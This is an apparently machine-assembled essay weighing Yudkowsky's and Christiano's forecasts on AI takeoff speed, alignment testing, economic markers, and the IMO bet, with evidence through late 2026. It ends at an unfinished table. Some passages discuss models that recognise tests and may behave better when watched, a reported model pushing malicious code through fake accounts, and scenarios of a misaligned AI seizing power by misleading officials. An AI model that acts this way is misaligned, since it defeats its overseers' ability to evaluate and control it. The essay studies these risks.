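In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether remedies for ten known faults, including deception and flattery, would still work on models larger than the one they were developed on. AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed remedies and tested them, using about 30 minutes of training on a single chip per attempt. The best remedies carried over to a benchmark the agents hadn't used, to audits with several turns of conversation, and to models up to 4.7 times as large as the original. They also beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

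Christiano's account predicts this kind of success, since he expects developers to keep adjusting their training as models grow, and Yudkowsky's doesn't rule it out. Making a model a thousand times larger would take between four and five successive 4.7-fold increases, and Yudkowsky would expect the fixes to hold at each one until the increase that made the model dangerous. Existing benchmarks could also measure all ten faults. Chen and colleagues chose them partly for that reason, because an automated researcher's mistakes are more dangerous on problems where nobody can reliably check the answer. Deliberate deception by a system more capable than its testers would be such a problem.

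Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was more pessimistic overall. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), he wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He wrote this seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, so the methods in that study had not removed the difficulty. His team now spends more time on problems in current models, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and anticipating how future training will affect alignment.

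Lindsey's statement is a judgement from experience, not an experiment that measured a rate, and the word "often" is consistent with the successes. Yudkowsky's theory predicts that alignment training will generalise poorly, but Christiano shares the worry about niceness, so the statement gives little reason to favour one view over the other. It does count against concluding from the advice experiment that developers now have a dependable method.

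The evidence that bad behaviour spreads easily while good behaviour has to be taught situation by situation is weaker than the statement and the work on insecure code may together suggest. GPT-4o gave good answers to nearly all sorts of questions before it was trained on insecure code, so its good behaviour had already spread widely, and a few hundred examples restored it afterwards. Researchers have no way to tell beforehand how far a particular lesson will spread.

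### When a model suspects a test

All these results depend on models behaving in tests as they would elsewhere. Models now often suspect they are being tested, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI has also warned that a model may change its behaviour when it recognises a test. If it does, its good results reveal less about what it would do outside tests.

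A pass is much weaker evidence of good behaviour if the model suspects a test. Suppose a developer thinks a new model is equally likely to be well behaved or badly behaved, and that a well-behaved model always passes. If a badly behaved model would pass only 10% of the time because it believes the situation is real, a pass raises the probability that the model is well behaved from 50% to 91%. If a badly behaved model would pass 90% of the time because it suspects a test, a pass raises the probability only to 53%. The developer sees the same score in both cases. A failure is still informative, because a model that was trying to look good would have avoided it.

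In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, described a real case in which Anthropic's tests for misalignment at first found none in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model turned out to be much better than its predecessors at recognising when it was being tested. Sonnet 4.5 had also trained on test-like dilemmas. These two explanations for its good score may be connected, because practising on thousands of artificial dilemmas could teach a model to recognise them.

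The experiments in *Teaching Claude Why* partly avoid this problem. Anthropic finished the first stage of training for both models it used before it published the blackmail scenario, so neither could have read about it. They might still have noticed that the scene looked staged, and even people with full access to the evidence can disagree about whether that explains a model's behaviour. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better in one evaluation because of improved training or because they knew about the evaluation.

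Yudkowsky predicted in his list that a system's behaviour would become a poor guide once it understood its own situation, and Christiano's argument about influence-seekers implies much the same. But a model that suspects a test may still do exactly what it would have done anyway, just as an honest employee doesn't need to behave differently during an audit. Yudkowsky and Christiano mainly disagree about whether researchers can keep finding ways to tell such a model from one that changes its behaviour when it notices a test. One way is to look inside the model, and in 2022 Christiano thought Yudkowsky was unreasonably pessimistic about this approach.

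### Good results from models too weak to be dangerous

Even a test that no model recognised would have limits. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent trials, a developer can be 95% confident that it would misbehave in fewer than about 0.3% of similar situations, which still allows up to about 3,000 cases in a million uses. This bound doesn't cover different kinds of situations, and a real opportunity to overpower humanity would be very different from a test set in a fictional office.

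Anthropic still has to make a judgement about such situations. Its August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in its models, partly because experience with earlier models makes such misalignment unlikely in newer ones. This is a version of Christiano's view that developers can carry knowledge forward while capability rises step by step. But the report lists as one limitation that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and Yudkowsky thinks this possibility makes such arguments fail.

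METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but removed nothing.

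METR's reason for its judgement matters more to this dispute than the judgement itself. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of attempting something catastrophic in a given year, and an attempt has one chance in 1,000 of succeeding. The yearly risk is then one in 10,000. If the model became capable enough to succeed half the time, the yearly risk would be 5%, five hundred times higher, even if its goals stayed the same. Years without a catastrophe would therefore show mainly that an attempt was unlikely to succeed.

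Both accounts predict low risk from models that can't yet do much harm, so METR's finding doesn't favour either. It does mean that the lack of serious harm so far isn't evidence that alignment is easy. Researchers inside the companies also distinguish between current and future models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that he thought most current language models were "pretty well aligned". He said that if he had to choose between the values that Claude 3 Opus and a typical human might each reach after long reflection, it would be close, but he would probably choose Claude's. He was still very worried about future models.

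*Teaching Claude Why* reaches a similar position through experiments. Kutasov and colleagues write that aligning superintelligent AI is still unsolved, that they lack systematic evidence about how their methods work at larger scales, and that their audits can't rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic. Their results are good evidence for Christiano's claim that people can learn about alignment before the first critical try. How much people can learn depends partly on how quickly AI improves, because that affects how long it stays powerful enough to be worth studying but too weak to overpower them.

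## Whether weaker AI transforms the economy first

If Christiano is right that AI will transform the economy early, people will have some years of experience with powerful AI before any system can overpower them. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, he turned this expectation into a forecast about world output, the total value of goods and services produced in a year.

### The doubling test

Christiano predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He calls this a slow takeoff. If the one-year doubling comes first, the takeoff is fast. He expected a similar pattern earlier on, with an eight-year doubling before any two-year doubling.

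At 3% growth a year, close to the recent rate, output takes about 23 years to double. To double in four years, it must grow about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. In the fast takeoff that Christiano argued against, growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period at 30%. Yudkowsky said in their 2021 chat that this still misdescribed his view, which includes no period of 3,000% growth. He was willing to argue for the fast side of the test if an AI that consumes the solar system within days counts as the first one-year doubling.

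The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, looked for fast doublings of world output in history that had no slower doubling before them. In one near case, output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before. He didn't count it because output had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200, and because the fall in output between 1100 and 1300 made the case unusual. Estimates of medieval output are rough, and growth over centuries is weak evidence about software.

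### Why a slightly weaker AI should come first

Christiano expects somebody to build a slightly weaker AI before anyone builds an incredibly powerful one, because a worse version of something is easier to build. He expects the weaker AI to have almost as large an effect on economic growth and military strength.

Investors have a reason to fund weaker AI first. Suppose a company could spend $10 billion to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, another company could probably have spent $5 billion on an AI that merely transformed the world, and made enormous profits in the meantime. If many investors are looking for such opportunities, it would be strange for all of them to miss this one.

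Yudkowsky rejects the second step. He argues that an AI built on 19 of the 20 ideas behind a later AI need not have 95% of its intelligence, or even 10% of its effect on the world. Besides humans and chimpanzees, his examples include the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built at the University of Chicago in 1942.

Yudkowsky expects a threshold when AI starts to improve AI, similar to the one in a nuclear pile. In a pile, a neutron splits an atom, which releases more neutrons that can split other atoms. The reaction depends on how many neutrons each generation produces for every neutron in the one before. Over 10,000 generations, a ratio of 0.999 shrinks the number of neutrons by a factor of about 22,000, while a ratio of 1.001 increases it by about the same factor. The two piles would use almost the same technology. Yudkowsky said that a pile just short of critical had existed an hour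 before the one that worked.

Christiano accepts that nuclear weapons are the biggest exception to his rule, but he thinks they were less abrupt than Yudkowsky's argument requires AI to be. The United States spent years and tens of billions of dollars developing the bomb, and it already accounted for about 35% of the world's spending on munitions. Christiano thought nuclear weapons would have needed a few more years and tens of billions more dollars to significantly increase destruction per dollar. The Wright brothers' aeroplane also had to improve greatly before it mattered, and by then aviation was becoming an industry with many competitors.

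The pile's history partly supports him. The reaction became self-sustaining in one afternoon, but the pile first ran at about half a watt, and the first nuclear explosion came more than two and a half years later. Crossing a technical threshold quickly doesn't guarantee a quick effect on the world. AI might not have the same delay, though, because developers can copy a program and give it more chips much faster than the United States could build uranium enrichment plants.

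### What happened with Go

Yudkowsky's other main example is AlphaGo, the program from the AI company DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He says it added little to earlier AI technology, yet broke the trend in how well computers played Go.

Christiano tried to measure how far AlphaGo broke from the earlier trend in Go programs. From 1980 to 2015, programs had improved by about one stone a year, where a stone is a unit of handicap between players. He took this as roughly 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. AlphaGo's successors were about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, so they had made 16 years of progress at the old rate in about five years. Part of that came from better hardware, and games between versions of the same program tend to exaggerate differences. Allowing for this, he thought DeepMind was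 about ten years ahead of the trend, and he admitted that this was a lot more than his earlier guess of five.

Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had chosen stones as the measure of progress in hindsight, because they made the trend look smooth. Christiano replied that his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, but he mainly argued that progress depends on spending. Before DeepMind, hardly anyone had invested in computer Go, and individual programmers had written some of the best programs. A large company can get years ahead of the trend by bringing a big team and far more computing power to a neglected problem. He expected this to be much harder in an industry that had already spent hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars.

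Christiano also said he would be more sympathetic to Yudkowsky's view if total spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion over its whole history to $1 trillion in a single year, because AI as a whole would then look much more like Go in 2015.

But a field's total spending doesn't show which research gets the money. Other companies were investing billions in better software while a small DeepMind team was building AlphaGo. Yudkowsky thinks a lethal AI could similarly come from a less popular line of research, where somebody spends $1 billion before anyone else has spent $100 million. So Christiano's argument works only if investors know roughly which kind of research leads to powerful AI. They may, but a trillion dollars spent on one design offers little protection against a breakthrough in another.

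According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky had debated this question in 2008 with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to arrive gradually, much as the industrial revolution did. Yudkowsky now thought that AlphaGo and large language models had proved Hanson wrong, and that Christiano was repeating Hanson's mistakes. Christiano said that none of this counted much against his own view. He added that if Yudkowsky wanted credit for future surprises, he should say in advance what he expected.

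### Working through the test

*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* objects that AI could improve without any jumps and still fail the doubling test. While AI is a tiny part of the economy, even rapid growth in its output hardly affects the total, so AI might become superhuman before the effect is noticeable. Christiano replied with a model in which world output is the sum of what humans and AI produce.

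Suppose human output stays at 100, while AI output, *A*, multiplies by *g* every year. The first one-year doubling starts when next year's total is twice this year's:

100 + *gA* = 2(100 + *A*), so *A* = 100/(*g* − 2)

If *g* is 2 or less, output never doubles in a year. The table shows total output in the years around the first one-year doubling for three larger values of *g*.

| Yearly growth factor of AI output | 4 years before | 3 years before | 2 years before | 1 year before | Doubling starts | 1 year later |
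|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 105 | 113 | 132 | 180 | 300 | 600 |
| 3 | 101 | 104 | 111 | 133 | 200 | 400 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 101 | 112.5 | 225 |

The takeoff is slow with a factor of 2.5, because total output nearly triples in the four years before the one-year doubling. With a factor of 3, output rises from about 101.2 to 200 in those years, just short of doubling, so the takeoff is fast. The boundary is a factor of about 2.97. It would move to about 3.2 if human output also grew by 3% a year, which is why Christiano treats tripling as roughly the boundary.

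With a factor of 10, output grows by only 12.5% in the four years before it doubles in a single year. Two years before the doubling, the economic figures would look almost normal. Yet AI output grows just as smoothly as it does with a factor of 2.5. A fast takeoff by this test would therefore refute Christiano's forecast, but it wouldn't show that AI had made the kind of sudden leap Yudkowsky describes.

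In 2018, Christiano gave a fast takeoff a 30% chance. In his later reply to the objection, he raised this to between 40% and 50%, but nearly all of that probability was for worlds close to the boundary between fast and slow takeoff. He gave less than 10% to something like an AI that appears out of nowhere.

He also pointed out that the simple model omits how humans and AI can produce more together than separately, which would make the economic effects arrive sooner. It also leaves out the computers and experiments that progress requires, which companies can't add as quickly as they can copy software. Another participant thought people would add little once AI could do nearly everything, because slow human steps would hold up the fast automated ones.

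AI might instead speed up AI research before it transforms the economy. Few people do this research, so AI that matched the output of millions of workers could greatly speed it up while still having little effect on a world economy of billions of people. Christiano thought the result might then depend on how much people value AI research compared with other work.

### Why growth might stay on trend

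Yudkowsky thinks a more capable AI may have little economic effect because governments and companies won't let it. In his example, researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the delay comes from getting permission to sell it, so an AI that could design one in an hour would save little time. Similarly, a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations is worth almost nothing in existing cities, though a country that built new cities around such cars could benefit enormously.

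World output is also the sum of a huge number of activities, many of which depend on one another, so delays in some soon limit the benefit of a great improvement in another. Yudkowsky therefore expects output to stay on trend until an AI can build its own technology without going through the human economy, where it would need regulators' approval and customers.

*Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* concludes that a world with very strong AI tools that don't make everyone rich should perhaps have another term. The way economists measure output could also hide part of the effect. Suppose people split their spending equally between two kinds of goods and always want equal amounts of each. If AI made one kind almost free and left the price of the other unchanged, people could afford only about twice as much of both, however capable the AI was.

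Christiano expected at least some countries to let AI help produce things like factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. Yudkowsky made an exception for products that regulators struggle to control. If he had to bet on a big jump in income from AI, he would choose something lightly regulated, such as coding assistants or romantic chatbots.

Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky said this sounded hard but was possible under his model. He would accept such growth as a sign that Christiano's forecast was coming true if AI clearly caused it and it wasn't just a recovery from a pandemic.

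Christiano saw that a bet on whether weaker AI will transform the economy first would be unfair to Yudkowsky, who couldn't win until the world ended. A year of normal growth also does little to settle the dispute, because Yudkowsky expects normal growth until the end and Christiano expects it until AI becomes a substantial part of the economy.

### Losing control before growth speeds up

Kokotajlo thinks world output is the wrong thing to measure even if Christiano's forecast is correct. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he argues that what matters is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the danger from AI. This could come years before or after growth speeds up.

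Before AI could accelerate the whole economy, companies would have to design and test new products and build factories, and most of the AI would have to be cheaper than the workers it replaced. Seizing power might take less time and fewer AI systems. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, a single AI that costs $1 million a day to run becomes the power behind a political faction. An AI whose safety training had failed might only need to persuade officials that the training had worked and that the people asking for more safeguards were too worried.

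Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but the growth of world output didn't pick up much until about 1850. A commenter replied that growth was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population grew by about 0.39% a year from 1500 to 1700, compared with 0.14% over the previous five centuries, and even 0.14% was fast by historical standards. Kokotajlo accepted that this weakened the example. The example still suggests that a change can be obvious in the leading countries but not in world figures, so an early AI boom might appear in American or Chinese output first.

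Kokotajlo also describes two scenarios in which Christiano's test could mislead. In the first, a government takes over the country's main computing centres and builds an AI as capable as a human. It costs $10,000 for each hour of thought, far too much to automate ordinary work, but it is clever enough to neutralise its opponents. People have already lost control, yet the economy later doubles over four years before it doubles over one, so the takeoff counts as slow. In the second, AI improves gradually, earns huge profits and alarms everyone, but nobody deploys it widely enough to raise growth before a much stronger system arrives. That takeoff would count as fast, even though people had plenty of warning.

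Kokotajlo would call a takeoff slow if the period before the point of no return had features such as warning shots, widespread concern about AI, several leading projects with real differences between their systems, and a world that had already become strange in other ways. These conditions are harder to measure than world output, but they matter more for whether people could prevent a takeover. He thought the share prices of AI companies were a better indicator than world output, though still not a great one.

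His criticism is strongest against using the test as a warning system. Christiano's broader claim that weaker AI will greatly change the world first could be true even if output stays normal, since AI might change research, politics or war before it affects growth.

### The 2021 markers in late 2026

In the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky pressed Christiano to say what the world would look like when things started to "get crazy". Christiano expected Google to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, and chip manufacturing to expand massively and bid up the prices of its inputs. He expected trillions of dollars in spending on AI and hardware research, largely in the hope of future profits, and probably trillions in AI revenues too. Yudkowsky said this all sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model.

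Christiano estimated at the time that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research. Spending on AI has since grown much larger. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports a forecast by the analyst firm TrendForce for nine large cloud companies in the United States and China. TrendForce expects their capital spending, which goes largely into data centres and equipment, to rise by 106% to $957 billion in 2026 and then to more than $1.5 trillion in 2027. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) reports that Google alone expects to spend between $195 billion and $205 billion in 2026.

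Google's total is about the size Christiano described for automated AI research, but only part of it could be going towards that, because the equipment it pays for also runs search and serves cloud customers. The nine companies' combined spending has roughly doubled in a year, from about $465 billion in 2025, which is well short of the tenfold jump that would have moved Christiano towards Yudkowsky's view. Their combined spending is still less than 1% of world output.

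The marker for chips looks closer to being met. Android Authority reported in December 2026 that, according to the market researcher IDC, supply agreements and AI orders take up about half of the world's available memory-chip capacity. IDC expects average smartphone prices to rise by about 29% in 2026 and shipments of phones and PCs to fall by about 14%. The Chinese newspaper 中国证券报 reported in *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026) that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had warned that AI spending has also increased demand for land, energy, construction and skilled labour before bringing broad productivity gains.

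AI revenues are still far below $1 trillion a year. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*), and by the end of October its revenue was running at about $81 billion a year. OpenAI's was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to The Wall Street Journal. The two annual rates add up to roughly an eighth of $1 trillion.

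Companies are spending in the hope of much larger revenues, as Christiano expected. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, which is about 11 times its yearly revenue at the October rate. Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion over a year, largely because of AI spending. If the expected profits don't arrive, companies may have to cut their investment long before AI transforms the economy.

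In his reply about the doubling test, Christiano said the biggest question was probably how large AI revenue would get before AI became transformative. He thought a slow takeoff would be very likely if revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, whether takeoff was slow would depend heavily on how people valued investments in AI.

Anthropic's annualized revenue was just above $65 billion at the end of July, according to Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). If its growth over the next three months continued, revenue would multiply by about 2.4 each year. That is close to the slow takeoff in the first row of the table. But three months at one company is very little evidence, and revenue doesn't include the benefits customers get beyond what they pay. Even at that pace, Anthropic would need almost three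 years to reach $1 trillion a year.

World growth has not sped up. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) expects 3.2% in 2026 and 3.3% in each of the next two years (Xinhua, *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026*, 2026). The IMF expects 3.1% in 2026, down from 3.5% in 2025 (Kurtenbach, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, 2026). This is partly because war in the Middle East has caused an energy shock. Lawder reports that strong AI investment is offsetting that shock (*AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*, 2026). AI is therefore already affecting growth, mainly because companies are spending so much to build it.

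Official forecasts for the next few years are far below a doubling. The OECD thinks wider and more intensive use of AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to yearly productivity growth. The IMF modelled a world in which AI investment pays off unusually well, and found that world output in 2029 would be only 0.6% higher than in its main forecast. The OECD also says that fewer than 10% of people use AI every day, and that most firms that have adopted it haven't reorganised their work around it. These forecasts mostly extend present trends, so they would miss the acceleration that Christiano expects.

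Christiano was much closer to right about investment and chips. Yudkowsky doubted that AI would attract trillions of dollars without first finding a way around regulation, but capital spending on AI alone is now approaching $1 trillion a year. Yudkowsky's expectation about output has been right so far, despite the autumn's burst of AI mathematics. Slow adoption of the kind he described may be part of the reason. However, Christiano never predicted 10% growth by 2026.

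The doubling test will become harder for Christiano to pass if AI keeps improving this quickly. He now thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence will arrive within a year if development doesn't slow. If it did, and output doubled within the following year, no four-year doubling could have come first, and the takeoff would be fast by his own definition. Output might instead take several years to respond, because even a superintelligence might need time to build factories and robots. A four-year doubling could then still come first, but it wouldn't show that weaker AI had transformed the economy before superintelligence existed.

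## The bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad

Yudkowsky and Christiano also looked for a prediction that would settle part of their disagreement before any AI catastrophe. In the comments on their 2021 chat, Christiano offered to bet on any topic in AI, science or technology that Yudkowsky chose. His own suggestions included benchmark scores, the market value of AI companies and progress in solar power. He expected smoother trends than Yudkowsky did, so he thought they would disagree at least a little about almost any number they picked.

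Yudkowsky thought their stories were too similar at the start, since both would forecast the next few years by extending present trends. They compared guesses about whether romantic chatbots would earn $1 billion a year before self-driving cars earned $10 billion, but did not bet on it. They also never found a clean example of something that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely and Christiano didn't, and that would be settled in time.

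Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about theorem proving, in which a program has to find a mathematical proof. Christiano extended the trend in published results and guessed that in five years, automated solvers could do about 10% of the problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), excluding geometry and one type of inequality. Yudkowsky suspected that the field needed one good idea, as computer Go had before AlphaGo. He said he wouldn't be at all surprised by shocking headlines in 2023 and an AI that mastered the Olympiad in 2024.

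The IMO is a yearly contest for the world's best high-school mathematicians. On each of two days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems, usually by writing a proof. Each problem is worth 7 points, so a perfect score is 42.

Christiano first gave an AI about a 1% chance of winning gold by 2024, and then less than 4% by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance by the end of 2025 at 16% or more. Christiano then checked ten past contests and found that he had underestimated how often four correct solutions were enough for gold. He thought even a very impressive program would probably miss gold in four of those years, might barely win it in four, and could plausibly win it in two. He raised his estimate to 8%.

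### The hardest problem

Christiano set out the final terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). Yudkowsky would win if an AI built before one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 could earn gold at that contest under the normal time limits.

Christiano worried that winning gold would depend too much on luck. Machines could already solve many geometry problems and some kinds of equation by brute calculation, so a program might win gold in a year when those came up. A commenter who had been on the jury of a similar contest thought that in 2015, for example, a specialised program might have scored 35 points while being nowhere near able to solve the hardest problem.

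So Christiano made a separate forecast, giving a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four years. To avoid arguments later, he fixed a rule for picking it. The hardest problem would be number 6, unless number 6 was geometry, or number 6 was algebra and number 3 was combinatorics. In those cases it would be number 3. Combinatorics problems, which are about counting and arranging things, often need an idea invented for that one problem, and Christiano expected this to be very hard for machines. Yudkowsky gave no figure for the hardest problem.

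### Five out of six

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental language model had solved the first five problems and scored 35 points, exactly enough for gold. A year earlier, Google had scored 28 points with more specialised systems that took longer than the contest allows. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), traders on prediction markets had thought gold unlikely.

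IMO graders marked Google's solutions. OpenAI worked separately from the organisers and had three former medallists mark its answers. The mathematician Terence Tao warned against comparing such results too simply with each other or with human scores. A team performing at bronze level may reach gold if, for example, it can submit the best of many attempts or quietly withdraw after failing.

Christiano had foreseen most of these difficulties. He had set out his conditions for conceding in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a Manifold prediction market about the bet. He ruled out partial credit, changes to the system after its developers saw the problems, and making a hundred full attempts and reporting whichever one won. He would accept a company's own marking if it looked defensible. After the results, a commenter under Christiano's post reported that the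 market had resolved to yes "with Paul confirming".

His forecast about the hardest problem did better. In 2025, number 6 was combinatorics and number 3 was number theory, so his rule picked number 6, which neither model solved. In 2024, number 6 was algebra and number 3 was combinatorics, so the rule picked number 3, which Google's AlphaProof didn't solve. AlphaProof did solve number 6 that year, which only five human contestants solved.

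### Scoring the bet

A common way to compare two forecasters is to divide the probability one gave to the actual outcome by the probability the other gave, then take the base-2 logarithm. The result is in bits, and each bit doubles the odds that the first forecaster has the better model.

If an AI wins gold, Yudkowsky gains log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit.

If no AI wins gold, Christiano gains log₂(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits.

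Someone who at first trusted the two men equally would now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. If no AI had won, they would have favoured Christiano by only about 1.1 to 1, because both had expected that outcome.

Christiano accepted this arithmetic but said it would be reasonable not to change one's mind much, since neither of them had thought carefully about the question. One commenter would have multiplied Yudkowsky's odds by only 1.05. The bet was also a weak test by design. Christiano could expect to gain about 0.04 bits from it by his own probabilities, and Yudkowsky about 0.05 bits by his. Either man would have needed 20 or more similar bets to expect a lead of one bit, so Christiano had good reason to want a bigger collection.

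Yudkowsky would have gained more, 1.9 bits, if he had said 30%. Christiano encouraged him to name a figure above 16% if he believed one, but he left it at 16%, so he too thought gold would probably not happen. A forecaster who had said 50% would have outscored Yudkowsky by more than Yudkowsky outscored Christiano.

The result does support Yudkowsky's doubt, expressed in the same thread, that people can reliably rule out an AI achievement more than about two years ahead. He complained that sceptics say "not in the next five years" and keep saying it until shortly before it happens. Christiano had put the probability at less than 4%, and then 8%, for something that was three years and eight months away.

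### What Christiano said he would conclude

Before anyone knew the result, Christiano wrote how a win for Yudkowsky would change his views. His probability of a hard takeoff would rise from perhaps 30% to 50%, because a gold medal would suggest that engineering effort and social factors limit AI progress more than the slow, smooth growth of models does. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to about 40%. He would also have to consider that his forecasts were too confident in general.

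Combined with his 8% for gold, the change from 30% to 50% implies that he gave an AI about a 13% chance of winning gold if a hard takeoff was coming and about a 6% chance if it wasn't. The difference is substantial, but an AI could still quite plausibly win gold in a world with a gradual takeoff.

He had also said beforehand that if an AI won gold in some of the years but couldn't solve the hardest problems, which is almost exactly what happened, he would change his mind in the same direction but by somewhat less. So he had not committed himself to 50% on the evidence of July 2025.

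Christiano thought the bet was weak evidence about whether AI progress is smooth. He had never worked on theorem proving, and the field had hardly any trend to extrapolate. Few companies had invested in it, and it had little economic value, whereas his argument for smooth progress is about crowded industries in which a small improvement is worth a lot of money. He later added on Manifold that he had raised his estimate within a week without seeing any new AI results. He thought he had at first overestimated how hard the problems were for AI, as people do with tasks in their own field. But he didn't attribute the whole loss to this, because public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

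The way AI won gold fits Christiano's general picture better than his losing the bet does. Two rivals got the same score within days of each other, using language models, the most heavily funded kind of AI. A third company, Harmonic, solved the same five problems with formal proofs that a computer could check. AI had also reached silver level a year earlier. In 2021, it was easy to imagine one small team suddenly winning with an unusual theorem prover, as DeepMind had at Go.

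Christiano had suggested a side bet that would have tested this. He gave an AI that won gold only about a 20% chance of solving all six problems. He guessed that Yudkowsky might say 50%, because Yudkowsky expected AI to jump straight past the human level. If Yudkowsky had agreed to that figure, the result would have gained Christiano about 0.7 bits and cancelled most of his loss. But the 50% was Christiano's guess, so he can't claim those bits.

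### An unusually easy gold

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argues in *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the 2025 contest happened to have the wrong mix of problems to reveal much about AI. The group used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, who coaches the US team. An Olympiad usually has two easy problems, two medium and two hard. In 2025, five of the six were rated 25 or less, which had happened in only one other year since 2000. The sixth was rated 50, which Chen calls "brutal".

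AI had already solved harder problems than the five it solved at the 2025 Olympiad. In May 2025, Google announced that one of its models had solved a US contest problem rated 30, and in 2024 AlphaProof had solved one rated 40. The 2025 Olympiad had no problems rated between 25 and 50, so it couldn't show whether the new language models had caught up with AlphaProof.

Epoch AI also found little sign of creativity in the proofs. The easiest problem for humans depends on noticing that, in a triangle of points, one of the lines must run along a side. A person can then finish the key step in a sentence, but the models took paragraphs of algebra to reach the same conclusion, perhaps because they lacked the spatial intuition. The models' reliability did impress Epoch AI. Each model had a single submission and produced five long arguments without a logical gap, in a form that no computer could check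 automatically.

This largely confirms Christiano's worry that an easy year would decide the bet. Yudkowsky still keeps his bit, since both men knew that difficulty varied from year to year and Christiano had allowed for it in his 8%. But the easy year makes the gold medal alone weak evidence of a sudden advance. Much stronger evidence came over the next 16 months.

### From gold medals to open problems

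In their September 2021 chat, Christiano said Yudkowsky's view seemed to imply that AI would move quickly from much worse than humans to much better. He thought it likely that AI would instead "move slowly through the human range on many tasks". He didn't say how many years would count as slow.

Tier 4 is the hardest section of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the month of the gold medals, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version. According to QbitAI, Epoch AI then declared Tier 4 saturated, meaning too easy to tell the best models apart.

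A jump like this can happen even if ability rises steadily. Suppose a scale of difficulty runs from 0, for a good school student, to 50, for the best living mathematicians, and AI climbs 10 points a year. It will take five years to cross this range. But if every problem on a test lies between 30 and 40, the score will go from 0% to 100% in one of those years. The Tier 4 scores therefore show only that AI crossed one difficult part of the range in about 14 months.

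Open problems are a better guide to the top of the range, because the best mathematicians have already tried them and failed. In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which refuted two assumptions about how fast any program can solve certain basic problems. Computer scientists had built a large body of theory on both. Vassilevska Williams wrote in a note on the paper that an internal Anthropic model had found the proof. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The fictional Sable had kept its proof of the same conjecture secret. In December, according to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces.

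How long the crossing took depends on where one starts counting.

| Starting point | Time until the proof of the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|
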